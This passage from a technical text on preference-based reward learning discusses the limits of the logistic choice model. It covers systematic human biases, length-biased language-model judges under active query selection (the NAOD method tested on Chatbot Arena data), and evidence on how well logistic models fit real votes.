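This is a particular concern for active learning, which deliberately changes the mix of queries. A model trained mostly on queries selected as informative will fit those well, but it may fit less well the comparisons that matter once the robot or chatbot is in use.

A perfect fit doesn't guarantee a good reward either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the logistic model always holds if, for each prompt, the winning reply is drawn from one distribution and the losing reply is drawn independently from another, though it can also hold for other data. Suppose a developer pairs replies from a strong language model with replies from a weak one and always labels the strong model's reply as the winner. The fitted reward of a reply is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model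 was than the weak one to write it. That reward may track quality, but it will also favor any stylistic habit that distinguishes the strong model from the weak one.

### Systematic bias

Random errors tend to cancel as answers accumulate, but systematic errors do not. Suppose that, on reflection, a person values only the helpfulness of a reply, so their true weights on helpfulness and length are (1, 0). When they answer, however, each extra unit of length adds half a unit to the margin in favour of the longer reply. Their answers then follow the logistic model exactly, with weights (1, 0.5). Asking more questions concentrates the estimate around the wrong weights, and no test of how well the model fits the choices can reveal the problem.

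Some biases are easier to deal with, such as a lean towards whichever option appears first, because the designer can randomise the order. With a lean of 1 in the log-odds and a margin of 1, the person picks the better option 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is 69%, close to the 73% for an unbiased person. Randomising the order doesn't correct a lean towards longer replies, because the longer reply is longer in either position.

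Where people look may also bias their answers. In the data on angles, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reports that each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. Being one step closer to the target raised a bar's log-odds by 1.14. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

### Biased judges and active selection

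Human labels are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge which of two replies people would prefer. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* explains how active selection can make such a judge's bias worse. Let d be the judge's probability of choosing the first reply minus the probability that people would choose it. The bias pulls the fitted weights in the direction of

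the average of d × ψ over the selected comparisons.

Suppose one reply in every pair is one unit longer than the other. On technical questions, the judge picks the longer reply 10 percentage points more often than people do, and on casual questions 10 points less often. If each kind of question makes up half of the data, the average of d × ψ for length is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0, and the biases cancel. If an active learner rates technical questions as more informative and picks them 80% of the time, the average becomes 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the system learns to favour long replies. A developer who checked the judge on the original data would have found no overall bias towards length.

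The researchers' remedy is to model the bias alongside the reward. They write the judge's answer as

P(first) = σ(w·ψ + a·b),

where b describes how the replies differ in ways the judge may overvalue or undervalue, and a is the unknown strength of each bias. A comparison is now less informative about w, because a judge's answer could reflect either the reward or the bias. Let A be the Fisher information about w, D the information about a, and C the part that mixes the two. The information about w that remains after estimating the bias is

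A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

For example, take two comparisons in which the first reply is one unit more helpful and the judge's answer is nearly even. If the more helpful reply is also one unit longer in both, then A, C and D all equal 0.5, and no information remains, because a preference for helpfulness can't be distinguished from a preference for length. If the more helpful reply is longer in one comparison and shorter in the other, then C = 0 and no information is lost. A good set of queries therefore varies what people value independently of what biases the judge.

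The researchers' selection rule, NAOD, prefers comparisons with the most remaining information and gives priority to the weights that most affect the chatbot's behaviour. They tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models, with 17 language models as judges. Each test combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret here measures how far the chatbot's behaviour under the learned reward departs from its behaviour under a reward fitted to separate human choices:

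| Rule for choosing comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design, ignoring the bias when choosing | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing comparisons with predicted answers near 50:50 (the entropy rule) did worse than choosing at random, and worse than collecting no new labels. One possible reason is that even a small bias decides the judge's answer when two replies are nearly equal. NAOD had 29% less regret than the same design without the adjustment, and did better in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. But the rules barely differed in how well they predicted people's choices, so the practical benefit depends on whether this measure of regret is the right one.

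The method also requires an estimate of the bias, which the researchers learned from 8,575 comparisons that both people and judges had answered. In a simulation with fewer past comparisons than new judge labels, ignoring the bias when choosing worked better than adjusting for a poor estimate of it. Adjusting was worthwhile by the time there were twice as many past comparisons.

### How well the logistic form fits real choices

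Despite these problems, the logistic model can describe real choices quite well. In the data on angles, the combined answers of all 25 people followed a logistic curve. But the individual curves had slopes ranging from 0.45 to 2.70, so a single β would have described many participants poorly.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* also tests the model on Chatbot Arena votes by checking whether odds multiply along a chain, as Luce's axiom implies. The test covered 15,001 votes on 32 language models, excluding ties (31% of the votes) and rarely compared pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was inconsistent with any set of scores. Sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average, and would have reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

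The votes therefore violate the logistic model slightly. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison. For a nearly even choice, this corresponds to an error of about three percentage points in the predicted probability, or two after a rough correction for sampling noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence against the model (p = 0.06).

The cause of the violation is also unclear. The votes come from many people with different questions, and pooling them can break the chain rule even if each person follows it. A response curve with a slightly different shape, such as the probit, can also break it.

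Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2022 that a tiny but badly placed error in the model of how a person chooses can make the reward inferred from their behaviour arbitrarily wrong. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

The logistic model is usually adequate when margins are moderate, errors are unrelated to the features, and the comparisons resemble those that the reward will later judge. With a lapse rate of 10%, for example, the error rate at a margin of 1 is 29% instead of 27%, but at a margin of 6 it is about 20 times what the logistic model predicts. The model is also safer for learning which option people prefer than how strongly they prefer it, since a person who lapses 10% of the time still picks the better option more often than not.

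Errors in the logistic model matter more in active learning than in passive data collection. Choosing queries by information gain favours large margins, where lapses do the most damage, and makes the selected comparisons less typical. A designer can check for both problems by including some randomly chosen queries and comparing the model's predictions with the answers. This would reveal a high lapse rate or a poor fit to ordinary comparisons, but not a consistent bias towards longer replies, because the fitted weights would already reflect that bias.
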